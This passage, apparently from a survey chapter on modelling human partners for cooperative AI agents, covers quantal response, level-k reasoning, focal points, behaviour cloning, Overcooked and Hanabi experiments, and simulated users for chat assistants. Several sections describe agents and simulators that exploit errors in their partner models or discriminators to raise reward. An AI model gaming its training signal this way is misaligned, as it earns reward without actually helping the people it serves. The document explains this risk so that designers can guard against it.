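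McKelvey and Palfrey show that in nearly all games the logit version selects one Nash equilibrium as the errors shrink to zero. In the stag hunt, following the solution from random play at λ = 0 as λ rises leads to both players joining. But two real people may not have formed their expectations this way. Correct beliefs are also more plausible among people who have played together for a while than between a person and an AI agent they have just met.

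Another objection is that the theory may be too flexible to test. In *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) prove that, without further assumptions about the errors, the theory can fit any pattern of behaviour in any game of simultaneous choices. The logit formula adds such an assumption, which implies, for example, that people pick the better of two options at least half the time. The model is much easier to prove wrong if the designer fits one λ and keeps it for new games instead of refitting it for each game.

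### Boltzmann-rational partners

A robot usually has to predict a whole course of action, such as someone's route across a kitchen. For this, roboticists often assume that the person is Boltzmann-rational, which means that the probability of a sequence of actions ξ is

P(ξ) = e^(βR(ξ)) / Σ e^(βR(ξ′))

where R(ξ) is the total reward of the sequence and the sum runs over all the sequences the person could choose. This is the logit formula with routes in place of single actions. By convention β plays the role of λ and has nothing to do with the β for disliking being ahead. The name comes from physics, where Boltzmann's formula gives the probability of a physical state from its energy.

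The robot can also use the formula in reverse, to infer what the person wants. Suppose someone is equally likely to be heading for the sink or the door. Stepping left is better than stepping right by 2 if they want the sink, and worse by 2 if they want the door. With β = 1, one step left raises the probability of the sink from 50% to 88%. With β = 0.1, it rises only to 55%, because a person that erratic could easily have stepped left by accident.

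The formula's predictions depend, awkwardly, on how finely the designer divides up the routes and on how long the task is. If one route passes to the left of a table and two almost identical routes pass to the right, all equally good, the formula gives a one-third chance of going left. If one of two routes is better by 0.1 per step and β = 1, the formula predicts that people choose the better route 62% of the time over 5 steps and 99% of the time over 50. A β fitted to short tasks can therefore make people look nearly infallible in long ones.

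The more serious problem for a cooperative agent is that the formula treats mistakes as random. Someone who does not know that a drawer exists will walk past it every time. A robot that assumes this person knows the whole kitchen and errs only at random will infer that they do not want what is in the drawer, and may never point it out.

### When the partners only have to match

Level-k reasoning is weakest in a common kind of cooperative task, where partners must make the same choice among equally good options. Suppose an agent and a person each choose one of two doors, and both score 1 if they choose the same one. Against a random level-0 partner, either door has an expected score of 0.5, so a level-1 player is indifferent. If level-1 players then choose at random, level-2 players are indifferent too, and so is every level above them. Adding noise does not help. With 100 doors, two such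 players would match 1% of the time.

People do far better. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York if they had made no arrangement, and the most common answer was Grand Central Station. Options that stand out to everyone in this way are called focal points.

Level-k reasoning can include focal points if level-0 players pick whatever catches their eye. Level-1 players then pick what they think will catch other people's eyes, and each higher level responds to the one below. The predicted focal point depends entirely on the level-0 rule, which cannot be derived from the payoffs. Team reasoning uses no hierarchy. A person asks "What should we do?", finds the plan that is best for the pair, and does their own part without first predicting what the partner will do.

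In *Explaining Focal Points*, Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010) tested whether people coordinate through salience or team reasoning. They asked people in Amsterdam and Nottingham to pick an option freely, to guess what someone else had picked, or to try to choose the same option as a partner. If people coordinate through salience, those trying to match should choose the option they would guess others pick. Under team reasoning, they may choose an option that nobody would pick otherwise. When the options were three 10s and a 9, each paying its face value for a match, people trying to match most often chose 9. If both partners pick a 10, they have only a one-in-three chance of matching, worth 3.3 on average. Among Ford, Ferrari, Porsche and Jaguar, they most often chose Ford, the odd one out.

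One of the two experiments strongly supported team reasoning and the other supported the cognitive hierarchy, so neither account explains everything people do. The choice of Ford is also ambiguous, because if a person sees the options as "the ordinary car" and "a luxury car", Ford is the best reply even to a partner who picks between those two descriptions at random.

*Focal Points Revisited* (Bardsley and Ule, 2017) used a game without this ambiguity. Two people each choose a whole number from 1 to 10. If the numbers match, both win that amount, and if they differ, both lose the larger one. The pair does best if both choose 10. Against a random partner, 10 loses 8 on average, while 2 and 3 lose the least, 5.2. Of 44 people, 64% chose 10 and 7% chose 2 or 3. When a computer chose the partner's number at random, only 11% chose 2 or 3, and the most common choice was 1. People seem to be poor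 at finding the best reply to a random partner, so such reasoning is unlikely to explain how they coordinate so well.

In a second experiment, Bardsley and Ule made the best joint choice harder to work out. In one version, a match on 8!/7! paid its full value and a match on any other number paid half. Between 46% and 50% of people still chose the team's best number in each of the three versions, while between 4% and 25% chose the best replies to a random partner. The best number was different each time, so people were not simply drawn to a favourite number such as 10. These results are strong evidence against a random level 0, but weaker evidence against hierarchies in general, because if level-0 players went for the largest prize, every level above them would choose the same numbers as the team reasoners.

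The choice between these theories can change what an agent does. In Skyrms's stag hunt, team reasoners hunt stag because 4 each is the best result for the pair. The cognitive hierarchy with a random level 0 predicts that 11% of players hunt stag. Hunting stag is worthwhile for the agent only if the chance that its partner does the same is at least 75%, so the agent would hunt stag if it modelled its partner as a team reasoner and hare if it used the cognitive hierarchy. Camerer and colleagues report that in games like this people tend to choose the option that does better against a random partner, which favours the hierarchy. Bardsley and Ule suggest that people reason as a team when both partners get the same payoff in every outcome. That would make team reasoning the better guess for common-payoff tasks but a risky one for a stag hunt, where a player who hunts stag alone gets less than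 their partner.

### Do language models find the same focal points?

An agent built on a large language model might have learned from its training text what stands out to people. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gave the Amsterdam and Nottingham questions to more than 20 models and measured how likely two randomly chosen players are to give the same answer, scaled by the number of options. When the task was to match, the models analysed in most detail did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones.

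The models also relied on different cues from people. In Nottingham, they favoured options in the middle, while people used a wider range of cues. More reasoning did not help, and one model often wrote an elaborate justification and then chose the first option listed. Asking for the most culturally relevant option raised the models' scores to human level or above. But the score measures how well models match each other, so a group of models could score perfectly by agreeing on an answer that no person would give.

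Aharon and colleagues also paired models with recorded human choices in a bargaining game. Two players assign each disk on a board to themselves or to the other, and both incur a penalty for every disk they disagree about. A simple program that used a visible focal point, giving each disk to the closest player, was already a good partner in this game, and the open model GPT-oss-120B did about as well.

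### Training level by level in Hanabi

Researchers have also used level-k reasoning to train agents. In Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and score up to 25 points by playing cards in the right order. In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) tried to prevent the private hint conventions that agents develop in self-play by starting from a level-0 player that makes random legal moves. Because this player's hints are random, the level-1 agent can rely only on what a hint literally reveals about the cards. Each higher level learns to play with the one below.

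Training one level after another worked poorly. The level-5 agent scored 22.8 with the level-4 agent it had trained with, but 17.0 with level-4 agents from other training runs, and about 20% of those games ended with the team losing all its points. The agent at each level had learned the quirks of a fixed partner, so private conventions returned. Cui and colleagues then trained all the levels at once, so that each agent's partner kept changing during training. The level-5 agent now scored 23.5 with its training partner and 23.2 with level-4 agents from other runs, and the team lost all its points in fewer than 1% of the games with those other agents.

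To estimate how well the agents would play with people, the researchers used a human proxy, a network trained by behaviour cloning on about 209,000 games from an online board-game site.

| Training method | Average score with the human proxy |
|---|---|
| Other-Play | 8.6 |
| Level-k, one level at a time | 13.0 |
| Poisson cognitive hierarchy, all levels at once | 14.6 |
| Level-k, all levels at once | 15.9 |
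| Off-belief learning | 16.0 |
| Best response to all levels | 16.6 |

Other-Play, an earlier method, stops agents from building conventions on interchangeable features of the game, such as the colours of the cards. Off-belief learning is another way of tying hints to their literal meaning, but unlike level-k training, it requires access to the game's simulator during training. The best agent in the table trained against the whole level-k hierarchy, with extra weight on the top two levels.

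The Poisson hierarchy gives high-level players better beliefs in the guessing game, but it performed worse than plain level-k here. Even its highest-level agents trained mostly with low-level partners, whose hints were unreliable, so the agents had less reason to give hints themselves.

The level-k agents scored higher with the proxy at each successive level, from 3.7 at level 1 to 15.9 at level 5, although people in guessing games rarely seem to think beyond two steps. In Hanabi, the levels are better understood as stages in building a shared language from literal meanings than as types of people. The result therefore supports level-k as a training method but is little evidence that human Hanabi players reason this way.

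None of these agents played with real people, and Cui and colleagues warn that they can still play poorly with unfamiliar partners. For example, with a bot that preferred to hint by colour, the best level-k agent scored 17.6, while an agent trained with off-belief learning scored 21.8. More recent work on coordinating with new partners, such as Simmons and colleagues', models limits on people's reactions and perception instead of how many steps ahead they think.

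## Learning the partner model from records of human behaviour

A designer has to write every part of a theory-based model, including the level-0 rule in a level-k model. Someone must notice a regularity in human behaviour and put it into an equation before the model can predict it. Theory-based models miss some regularities. For example, the Fehr–Schmidt formula cannot produce the gifts between nothing and half that some people give in the dictator game.

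Researchers who prefer learned models point out that people deviate systematically from theories of behaviour. These deviations show up in records of what people do, so a flexible model can reproduce them without anyone having to identify them first. The argument is strongest for tasks made up of thousands of small decisions. In the *Overcooked* kitchens that Carroll and colleagues built, people move much more slowly than an optimal planner predicts, and they use both pots in a kitchen where self-play agents use only one. Theories of fairness or depth of reasoning don't cover these behaviours. A learned model can also keep improving as records accumulate, while a formula with two parameters stops improving once there is enough data to estimate them accurately.

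### How behaviour cloning works

Behaviour cloning treats predicting what people will do as an ordinary classification problem. The designer splits each recorded game into pairs of a situation and the action a person took in it. A two-player game of 1,200 steps yields 2,400 pairs.

The designer then describes each situation in numbers, called features. Carroll and colleagues used 64, including the positions of the other player, the nearest onion and the nearest pot relative to the person. An onion two squares to the left is therefore described in much the same way wherever the person stands, so the network can learn more from a few games. Choosing these features required assuming that people respond to them, so a learned model still contains assumptions about people, though far weaker ones than a utility function does.

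A neural network takes the features and gives a probability for each available action. In *Overcooked* there are six: four moves, waiting, and using whatever is in front of the player. Training adjusts the network to reduce the cross-entropy loss,

L = −(1/N) Σ ln π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

where N is the number of pairs and π(aᵢ | sᵢ) is the probability that the network gave to the action the person actually took. If that probability was 0.9, the pair adds 0.11 to the sum. If it was 0.1, the pair adds 2.3, so confident mistakes weigh heavily.

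Suppose the records show 100 people facing the same stag hunt, 70 of whom chose the joint task. If the network assigns probability q to the joint task, its loss is −(0.7 ln q + 0.3 ln(1 − q)), which is lowest at q = 0.7. The clone therefore learns how often people make each choice, including by mistake, but not why they make it.

A clone that learns only how often people take each action can misrepresent them when people differ. In a ring-shaped kitchen, for example, half the people might always walk clockwise and half always anticlockwise. A clone that sees only the players' positions learns to go each way half the time, so it may turn round after every step, which none of those people would do. *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (Trivedi, Sharma and Parkes, 2026) addresses this with a clone that periodically uses its own recent behaviour to generate a compact representation of what it is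 trying to do, and chooses its actions accordingly. In *Overcooked*, this clone scored higher with human proxies than clones trained by other methods did, but the comparison involved no real people.

The designer then freezes the clone and places it in the simulated kitchen, where the agent learns a best response to it by reinforcement learning. Carroll and colleagues found that when the clone was competent, agents often never learned to cook and left the clone to collect the reward alone. On four of their five layouts, they therefore began by training the agent with a copy of itself and gradually replaced the copy with the clone.

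### How small errors add up

A clone can predict human behaviour in recorded situations well and still go wrong in simulation, where its own actions help determine which situation comes next. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain that a clone that errs with probability ε in the situations the demonstrator encounters can make on the order of εT² mistakes over T steps.

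The square comes from the worst case, in which the first mistake takes the clone somewhere that no record covers, and it then errs at every remaining step. A first mistake at step 1 costs T mistakes, one at step 2 costs T − 1, and so on. Each step has a probability of roughly ε of being where things first go wrong, so the expected total is about

ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) ≈ εT²/2

With an error rate of one in a thousand and a game of 400 steps, a clone that recovered at once from each mistake would make 0.4 mistakes per game on average. In the worst case, the approximation gives 80 mistakes and an exact calculation gives about 70. For small error rates, doubling the length of the game doubles the number of mistakes for the clone that recovers at once and roughly quadruples the worst-case number.

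Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that this picture is too pessimistic for some demonstrators. They consider a clone that trains with the cross-entropy loss, uses the same network at every step and could in principle represent the demonstrator exactly. If the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, the number of recorded games needed to keep the total loss below a given level grows only in proportion to the length of the game. If the demonstrator's choices vary, quadratic growth is unavoidable in the worst case. People's choices vary, so the improvement helps a partner model only where mistakes are easy to recover from.

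These results concern a clone that imitates a person acting alone. A partner model has a second problem, because the records show people playing with people and the clone has to play with an agent. An agent that moves faster than any person, or stands where nobody would stand, creates situations unlike those in the records even if the clone never errs. However, the clone's errors compound only in simulation. If the agent uses the clone during a real game to predict the person's next action, the person's actual move determines what follows, so a wrong prediction is not carried forward.

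### An agent that profits from the clone's errors

Reinforcement learning makes matters worse because it favours whatever behaviour scores highest with the clone, including behaviour that scores well only because the clone is wrong. Suppose one familiar way to share the kitchen scores 5, and ten unfamiliar ways would each score 3 with a real person. For each unfamiliar way, the clone's errors independently make the simulated score either 0 or 6 with equal probability, so the errors average out to zero. But the chance that at least one of the ten appears to score 6 is 1 − (1/2)¹⁰, or 99.9%, so the agent will almost certainly settle on one of them, expecting 6 but scoring 3 with a real person.

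More options or a more thorough search would not help this agent, because either makes it more likely to find a favourable error in the partner model. A rising reward during training is therefore weak evidence that an agent is becoming a better partner. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) describe the same danger for chatbots in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. As the assistant changes, it may steer conversations into situations where the simulated user no longer behaves realistically, and learn to exploit this.

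### New data and adversarial imitation

The most direct remedy is to collect data in the situations that the current policy brings about. In DAgger, the method of Ross and colleagues, the clone acts, the demonstrator labels each situation it reached with the action they would have taken, and the clone retrains on all the data so far. After enough rounds, the clone's performance falls short of the demonstrator's by at most about uTε, where u is the most that a single mistake can reduce performance and ε is now the error rate in situations that the clone itself reaches. This bound is linear in T if people can recover from a mistake within a few steps. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that in the worst case, where people cannot recover, questioning the demonstrator has no advantage over plain cloning.

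Carroll and colleagues propose the equivalent for a partner model: let people play with the current agent, add those games to the records and retrain the clone. Each round takes human time, and the retrained agent may again behave in ways that the records do not cover. For chatbots, Suh and colleagues suggest a less demanding measure, starting each simulated conversation partway through a real one and continuing it for only a few turns. This gives errors less time to build up, but the assistant may never learn habits whose benefits come later, such as asking a clarifying question.

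*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced an adversarial method in which the imitating policy acts in simulation while a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish its behaviour from the recorded behaviour. The policy earns reward when the discriminator cannot tell the two apart. Drifting into situations that people never reach lowers the reward, which discourages the policy from doing so, whereas plain cloning never visits such situations during training. But in preliminary tests by Carroll and colleagues, the adversarial method produced worse models of *Overcooked* players than cloning did.

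A model trained against a discriminator can also exploit the discriminator's errors. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) reports that simulated chatbot users reached the maximum score against a fixed discriminator within 75 training steps by writing much longer messages and ending conversations in fewer turns. The paper's remedy is to keep retraining the discriminator on the simulator's latest output.

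### Cloned cooks in *Overcooked*

Carroll and colleagues ran the original test of whether a clone makes a useful training partner. In their version of *Overcooked*, two players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps, put the soup in a dish and deliver it for a shared reward of 20. They recorded pairs of people playing in five kitchens and discarded games that were too short or very poor, which left 12 to 17 games per kitchen.

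| Layout | Games | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 16 | Avoiding collisions in a small space |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 17 | Doing the jobs that one's own side makes easier |
| Coordination Ring | 16 | Getting past each other on a circular path |
| Forced Coordination | 12 | Passing things across, as neither player can serve soup alone |
| Counter Circuit | 15 | Handing onions over the counter instead of carrying them round |

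For each kitchen, the researchers trained a clone on half of the games and a separate human proxy on the other half. The agent trained with the clone and then played with the proxy, so it could not score well merely by memorising its training partner. The clone and the proxy sometimes got stuck, for instance by repeatedly walking into the other player, so the researchers made them take a random action after three steps in the same place.

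The comparison included two kinds of agent trained without human data. One trained in self-play. The other came from population-based training, in which several agents train with one another and altered copies of the best replace the worst. Both did extremely well with their own kind, but with the proxy they struggled to match even the clone used directly as an agent. The agent trained with the clone did better than all three, but worse than an agent trained with the proxy itself. That gap shows how much performance can be lost when the training partner and the test partner are different models of the same population.

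The researchers also tried planning instead of reinforcement learning, on the two layouts where the computation was feasible. A planner that expected an optimal partner did badly with the proxy, largely because it expected the proxy to move faster than it did. A planner that knew the proxy's exact policy did well. But a planner that used the clone as its model of the proxy often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and earned little or nothing. To keep the computation manageable, both the planner and the simulated person always took their most likely action, so nothing could break the loop. A roughly correct model was therefore enough for reinforcement learning but not for this planner.

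Next, 60 people recruited online each played all five layouts with one of three agents. The agent trained with the clone scored higher than the other two on three layouts and about as high as the better of them on the remaining two. Agent type had a significant effect overall (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01), and the agent trained with the clone differed significantly from those trained by self-play (p = .01) and population-based training (p < .01). On some layouts, people did better with this agent than pairs of people had done together.

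That analysis leaves out games in which participants seemed to be testing the agent instead of cooking, for example by getting in its way. With those games included, the effect of agent type shrinks (F(2,250) = 4.10) and the advantage over self-play just misses significance (p = .06). Excluding them is reasonable for measuring how well the agent works with someone who is trying to cooperate. But people do test new machines, and the clone had learned only from games between people.

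The agent's advantage was smaller in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. Carroll and colleagues suspect this is because the clones there scored well below the average person and predicted people poorly. The advantage was also smaller with people than in simulation, probably in part because people learn to work around a rigid agent during play, which the proxy could not do.

### Did the agent learn about people or about noise?

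Perhaps the clone helped only because it was erratic. A clone acts more randomly than a self-play partner, so an agent that trains with it learns to handle more of the situations that can arise in the kitchen. If so, the noise would not need to resemble human behaviour.

Carroll and colleagues raise this possibility themselves and think it unlikely. They argue that population-based training should also produce robust agents, yet its agents failed in the same way as self-play agents. They add that planners can handle any situation by design, yet the planner that modelled its partner as optimal also failed. The argument about planners is stronger, since that planner clearly failed because its model of its partner was wrong. The argument about population-based training is weaker because the population contained only three agents and so offered little variety. The experiment also lacked the most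 informative comparison, an agent trained with a partner as noisy as the clone but unlike a person. The researchers accept that training on a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost performance, and later work on agents trained without human data explores that possibility.

A clone's noise teaches an agent little robustness, if any. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) adapted unit tests from software engineering into short *Overcooked* scenes in which the right response is obvious. In one, a finished soup is on the counter. In another, the partner stands still, as if away from the keyboard, and the agent should take over. None of the agents they trained by reinforcement learning scored above 65%. A hand-written planner scored 86% on unusual situations and 95% on unusual partners.

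Training with 20 clones instead of one improved the test scores and the average reward, even though the clones learned from the same games and differed only in their random starting points. Starting the training games from situations in the human records also raised the test scores, but the average reward stayed level or fell. A designer who looked only at average reward would have rejected that change. A user study of ordinary size could also miss the benefit, because 60 participants may not include anyone who wanders off mid-game, as some of a million users certainly will.

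### Simulated users for language-model assistants

Developers increasingly train chat assistants in conversation with a simulated user, usually a language model instructed to play the part. Suh and colleagues compared this practice with behaviour cloning. To clone users, they fine-tuned a language model on the users' side of WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots, to produce the next user message from the conversation so far.

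Their three role-playing simulators used the same underlying model without the fine-tuning. The basic one received a goal and an instruction to act as a user, the second began with a real user's opening message, and the third received a persona, such as an impatient user. The researchers then trained copies of one small assistant, each with a different simulator, and kept everything else the same. Other language models scored each conversation, and each copy learned to raise its score.

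In the human test, 283 people worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. In each of at least five turns, they chose the better of two replies, one from each of two anonymous assistants. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% of comparisons with the initial assistant (95% confidence interval 54.3 to 61.8) and 57.3% of those with the assistant trained by basic role-play. The role-play assistant won 50.6% of its comparisons with the initial one (46.5 to 54.9), so its training had no detectable benefit for people.

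The researchers also used WildBench, a benchmark in which language models judge replies to real user requests, and a second fine-tuned simulator that none of the assistants had trained with. This simulator had learned from conversations with different chatbots from a later period.

| Simulator used in training | Win rate over initial assistant, people | Win rate over initial assistant, WildBench | Score with the unseen simulator |
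|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-play | 50.6% | 55.4% | 73.0 |
| Role-play with a real opening message | – | 59.9% | 74.7 |
| Role-play with a persona | – | 61.3% | 76.8 |
| Fine-tuned on real user messages | 58.1% | 68.4% | 82.8 |

The initial assistant scored 61.1 with the unseen simulator, so all the training helped somewhat. But much of what the role-play assistants learned worked only with role-players. The assistant trained by basic role-play scored 88.5 with its own training partner, almost the same as the other assistant's 88.7 with that partner. With the fine-tuned simulator, they scored 72.9 and 82.5 respectively. In a similar comparison with the assistant whose role-player used real opening messages, the gap widened as conversations grew longer, much as one would expect if errors compound.

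A larger simulator helped only if it had learned from people. Increasing the size of the fine-tuned simulator from 7 to 32 billion parameters raised the WildBench win rate over the initial assistant from 67.9% to 75.0%. Larger and more capable models brought no significant gain when they role-played with personas. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger model writes more fluently without becoming more like a user.

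Here too, variety could explain part of the result, since real users are more varied than role-players, and personas alone improved the role-play assistants. The scaling result suggests that realism matters too, because the larger fine-tuned simulators also predicted real messages better. The human test was narrower than the benchmark, covering only English writing tasks and only the weakest role-player. The gap to a role-player with a persona would probably be smaller. On WildBench, the choice of simulator made no significant difference for mathematics and coding, where a reply is mostly right or wrong.

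The experiment compares a learned model fitted to records of users with one that was not, so it does not test theory-based models. A fitted theory of behaviour might have done better or worse than either. A role-playing language model is not theory-based because it has no utility function and no parameter like α or τ that a researcher could fit to a person and reuse in another game. It learned from text and was then trained to be helpful, which is why the users it plays tend to be cooperative and well organised.

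### What role-playing models get wrong

Role-playing language models can also be poor stand-ins for people in simple games. In *LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates*, Justus and Baber (2025) described 15 positions from a stag hunt on a small grid to language models and asked which animal to hunt. They compared the answers with those of two expert judges and 30 ordinary participants, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa with the experts was about 0.6 for the two larger models but only 0.07 for the participants.

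Justus and Baber take this as support for using such models as human proxies, but it supports using them only as proxies for experts. These participants chose very differently from the experts, and an agent that will work with ordinary people needs a model of the choices those people make. Telling the models to be risk-averse or risk-seeking pushed them towards hares or stags, which produced a spread of behaviour more like the participants'. But a designer would still need records of real people to choose the right mixture of instructions.

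*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) measured how far such errors distort task difficulty. A fixed agent completed 63.6% of customer-service tasks with real users, but between 82.4% and 84.4% when leading commercial models played the users. With two smaller models not trained as simulators, its completion rate was about 15 points lower than with real users. Purpose-built simulators all produced rates closer to the one with real users, though still up to 10.3 points off.

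Their own simulator, also called MIMESIS, is first trained by cloning on human conversations. It is then trained on conversations in which users had reported why they sent each message and what they thought of the reply, which teaches it to produce a private thought before each message. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards it for showing 13 kinds of behaviour the researchers had identified in the data, such as changing the requirements midway or refusing to clarify a request. This qualifies the claim that data can capture people's habits without anyone naming them, because the researchers named these 13 and trained for them explicitly so as not to rely on imitation alone.

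Agents trained with MIMESIS averaged 29.5 across eight environments, compared with 26.1 for agents trained with GPT-5.5 in the user's role. They did better with each of nine simulated users that neither group had trained with. Their average rose to 31.1 when they also received coaching notes during training, written from the simulator's private thoughts. All nine test users were language models, so the size of any gain with people remains unmeasured. A real gain is plausible because, in the experiment by Suh and colleagues, results with unfamiliar simulators agreed in direction with results with people.

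## Combining theory with learned components

A fixed formula misses any habit that nobody has written into it, and a model trained to imitate recorded play can fail in situations the recordings don't cover. Researchers build hybrid models to avoid both problems. These models use theory for what should stay the same across situations, such as a preference for higher payoffs, and learn from data what theory leaves open, such as how often people make mistakes.

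The best argument for this division is that human data are scarce compared with the situations people can face. A game with two players and two actions each has eight payoffs. If every payoff is a whole number from 1 to 50, there are about 39 trillion such games, and no experiment will cover more than a tiny fraction of them. A network without theory has to learn from examples that people compare what the two actions would earn them. If the model's structure already includes this comparison, the examples can be used to learn what is still unknown.

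A hybrid model can still fall short because its theory is wrong in a way that the learned part cannot correct, or because the learned part is so flexible that the theory hardly matters. In the second case, readers can easily mistake the model's good predictions for a success of the theory, because the equations look familiar.

### A theory whose settings change with the game

Zhu and colleagues collected 93,460 decisions from 4,673 people in 2,416 two-by-two games, 17 times as many games as the largest earlier meta-analysis. They generated 1,208 payoff tables at random and counted each twice, once from each player's side. Each person played 20 different games, each with a new opponent, and got no feedback between games. The choices therefore show how people act in an unfamiliar game with a stranger.

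Each model had to predict what share of people chose a given action in each game. Completeness puts the model's error on a scale from random guessing, at 0%, to a neural network that learned directly from payoffs and choices, at 100%. For squared error,

completeness = (E_random − E_model) / (E_random − E_network)

where E is the average squared difference between predicted and actual shares. The 2024 preprint by Zhu and colleagues gives an error of 0.0875 for random guessing, 0.0073 for the network and 0.0218 for a level-1 model with noise and risk aversion. The level-1 model's completeness is therefore 0.0657/0.0802, or 82%. The researchers repeat the calculation with R², which measures how closely predictions follow the observed shares, and average the two results.

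| Model | Completeness |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 22% |
| Level-1 with noise and risk aversion | 82% |
| Level-2 with risk aversion and separate values for people's own noise and the noise they expect from others | 86% |
| Level-1, with a network setting people's own noise for each game | 91% |
| Level-2, with networks setting both kinds of noise for each game | 96% |
| Mixture of levels, with networks setting the mixture and both kinds of noise for each game | 97% |

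These are the published figures; the preprint gave Nash equilibrium 24%, based on R² alone. By squared error, equilibrium did worse than random guessing (0.1625), because its predictions are often all-or-nothing and produce large errors when wrong.

In the 97% model, networks use the eight payoffs to set the theory's parameters rather than to predict a choice directly. One network gives the shares of people who reason zero, one, two or three steps ahead, another gives how noisily people choose, and a third gives how noisily they expect their opponent to choose. The quantal response formula turns these parameters into a prediction. With the reasoning level fixed at two, the precision of people's own choices averages 9.28, and the precision they attribute to others averages 1.09. People in the fitted model choose fairly consistently but expect their opponents to choose erratically. In a stag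 hunt, someone who thinks this way may avoid the joint task even with a reliable partner.

Theory with the same settings for every game accounts for 82 to 86 of the 97 points. How much the theory contributes to the rest is harder to determine, because a noise setting (λ) that changes with the game can hide the theory's errors. In the stag hunt with payoffs of 8, 3 and 1, a level-1 player values joining at 1.5 more than the safe task. A λ of 0.13 fits the data if 55% of people join, and a λ of 1.96 fits if 95% join. The theory only has to identify the more popular option, and the network can supply the exact share. A mixture of levels loosens even this requirement. The theory still rules out some outcomes, such as most people choosing an action that pays less whatever the opponent does. Putting the same networks inside a deliberately wrong theory would show how much the structure contributes,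 but the comparison includes no such model.

The benchmark network is close to the best that any model could do. With about 39 decisions per game, even a perfect model would have an error of about 0.004 because of chance differences in who took part. If completeness were measured against that perfect model instead of the network, the hybrid would score about 94% and the network about 96%.

Zhu and colleagues also tested models fitted to the main data on 500 new games with new participants. The hybrid's error was 0.0081, compared with 0.0203 for the level-1 model with fixed settings. The same random procedure generated both sets of games, so the new games were of the same kind as the originals. The result still shows that the networks had not simply memorised a noise setting for each game.

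Like those of the cognitive hierarchy, these predictions describe a population, which is a limitation for an agent. The researchers studied how behaviour differs between games, not between people.

### Imitation that also aims to win

Level-k models suit games with a handful of options, but each level's best move is hard to work out at every turn of a long card game. For such tasks, designers can start with a clone of human players and improve it through reinforcement learning, with a penalty for straying from the original clone's behavior. The only theory in this design is the assumption that people are trying to score points.

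The penalty is usually a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the clone gives action a the probability π_BC(a) and the new policy gives it π(a), then

D(π_BC ‖ π) = Σ π_BC(a) · ln(π_BC(a)/π(a))

and training minimises

(1 − w) · L_game + w · D(π_BC ‖ π)

where L_game falls as the policy scores more points and w, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the penalty.

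Suppose the clone assigns each of two hints a probability of 0.5. A policy that gives them 90% and 10% of the time has a divergence of 0.51, and one that gives them 99% and 1% of the time has a divergence of 1.61. If the clone always gives the first hint and the policy gives the second 10% of the time, the divergence is only 0.11. The penalty therefore discourages a policy from dropping human habits more than from adding a few new ones.

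The penalty also has a close link to quantal response. If π and π_BC swap places in the divergence, the best policy for a single choice is

π(a) ∝ π_BC(a) · e^(u(a)/c)

where u(a) is the average payoff of action a and c is the weight of the penalty relative to payoff. This is the logit formula, except that it starts from the clone's probabilities instead of equal ones. If the clone picks A 70% of the time and B is better by 1, the policy picks B 34% of the time with c = 5 and 54% with c = 1. People in this model do what they usually do, with a shift towards what pays.

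The approach goes back to work from 2022 on Diplomacy, a board game of shifting alliances, and on Hanabi. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) used it to build human proxies for Hanabi from 147,621 games on the website hanab.live, 101,096 with two players and 46,525 with three. Players there share conventions about what hints mean but combine those conventions in different ways.

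Without further training, three-player teams of clones lost all their lives, and so scored zero, in 71% of games. After reinforcement learning with a penalty weight of 0.1 to 0.3, this fell to 0.3%. Their average score rose by about 15 points to 21, and the two-player proxies gained 3 or 4 points to reach about 23. People averaged 23 in both the two-player and three-player games on record.

A higher score could mean that the proxies no longer played like people, so the researchers checked for this. On human games held back from training, the two-player proxies' most likely move matched the human move 63% of the time, compared with 67% for the clones. With three players, the figures were 44% and 51%. The two-player proxies gave hints on 45% and 48% of the turns when they could, compared with 47% for people. They also had about as much information as people did about the cards they played.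 When proxies played with the original clones, the teams usually either coordinated well or failed completely, and failures were common when two clones joined one proxy.

The most informative check removed the penalty. Policies that started from the same clones but trained for reward alone quickly lost the ability to play even with copies of themselves. They slowly improved again, but coordinated poorly with both the proxies and the clones. Human data without reward had produced brittle players, and reward without the penalty produced players that no longer fit human conventions, so both parts of the design were necessary here. However, the comparisons all involve records or simulated players, and Dizdarević and colleagues write that the "ultimate validation" would be games between the proxies and people.

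### What 1,000 human games are worth in Hanabi

The proxies serve as test partners in a public challenge. Dizdarević and colleagues released 3,079 of the human games, including 1,000 for training in each version, and kept the proxies on their own server so that nobody could train against them. Each registered agent plays 1,000 games with the proxies.

Several baseline agents use methods from earlier work, such as self-play, Other-Play, off-belief learning and the best response to a clone. Fictitious co-play trains an agent with a varied population of self-play agents, including earlier, weaker versions of those agents. DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, was also tested with and without a description of the human conventions.

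| Agent | Two players, mean (median) | Three players, mean (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | 21.0 (22) | – |
| Best response to a clone | 19.4 (20) | 11.9 (12) |
| Fictitious co-play | 14.0 (16) | 11.6 (6) |
| Other-Play | 13.9 (19) | 12.9 (18) |
| Clone improved by reward, with the KL penalty | 12.8 (15) | 14.0 (16) |
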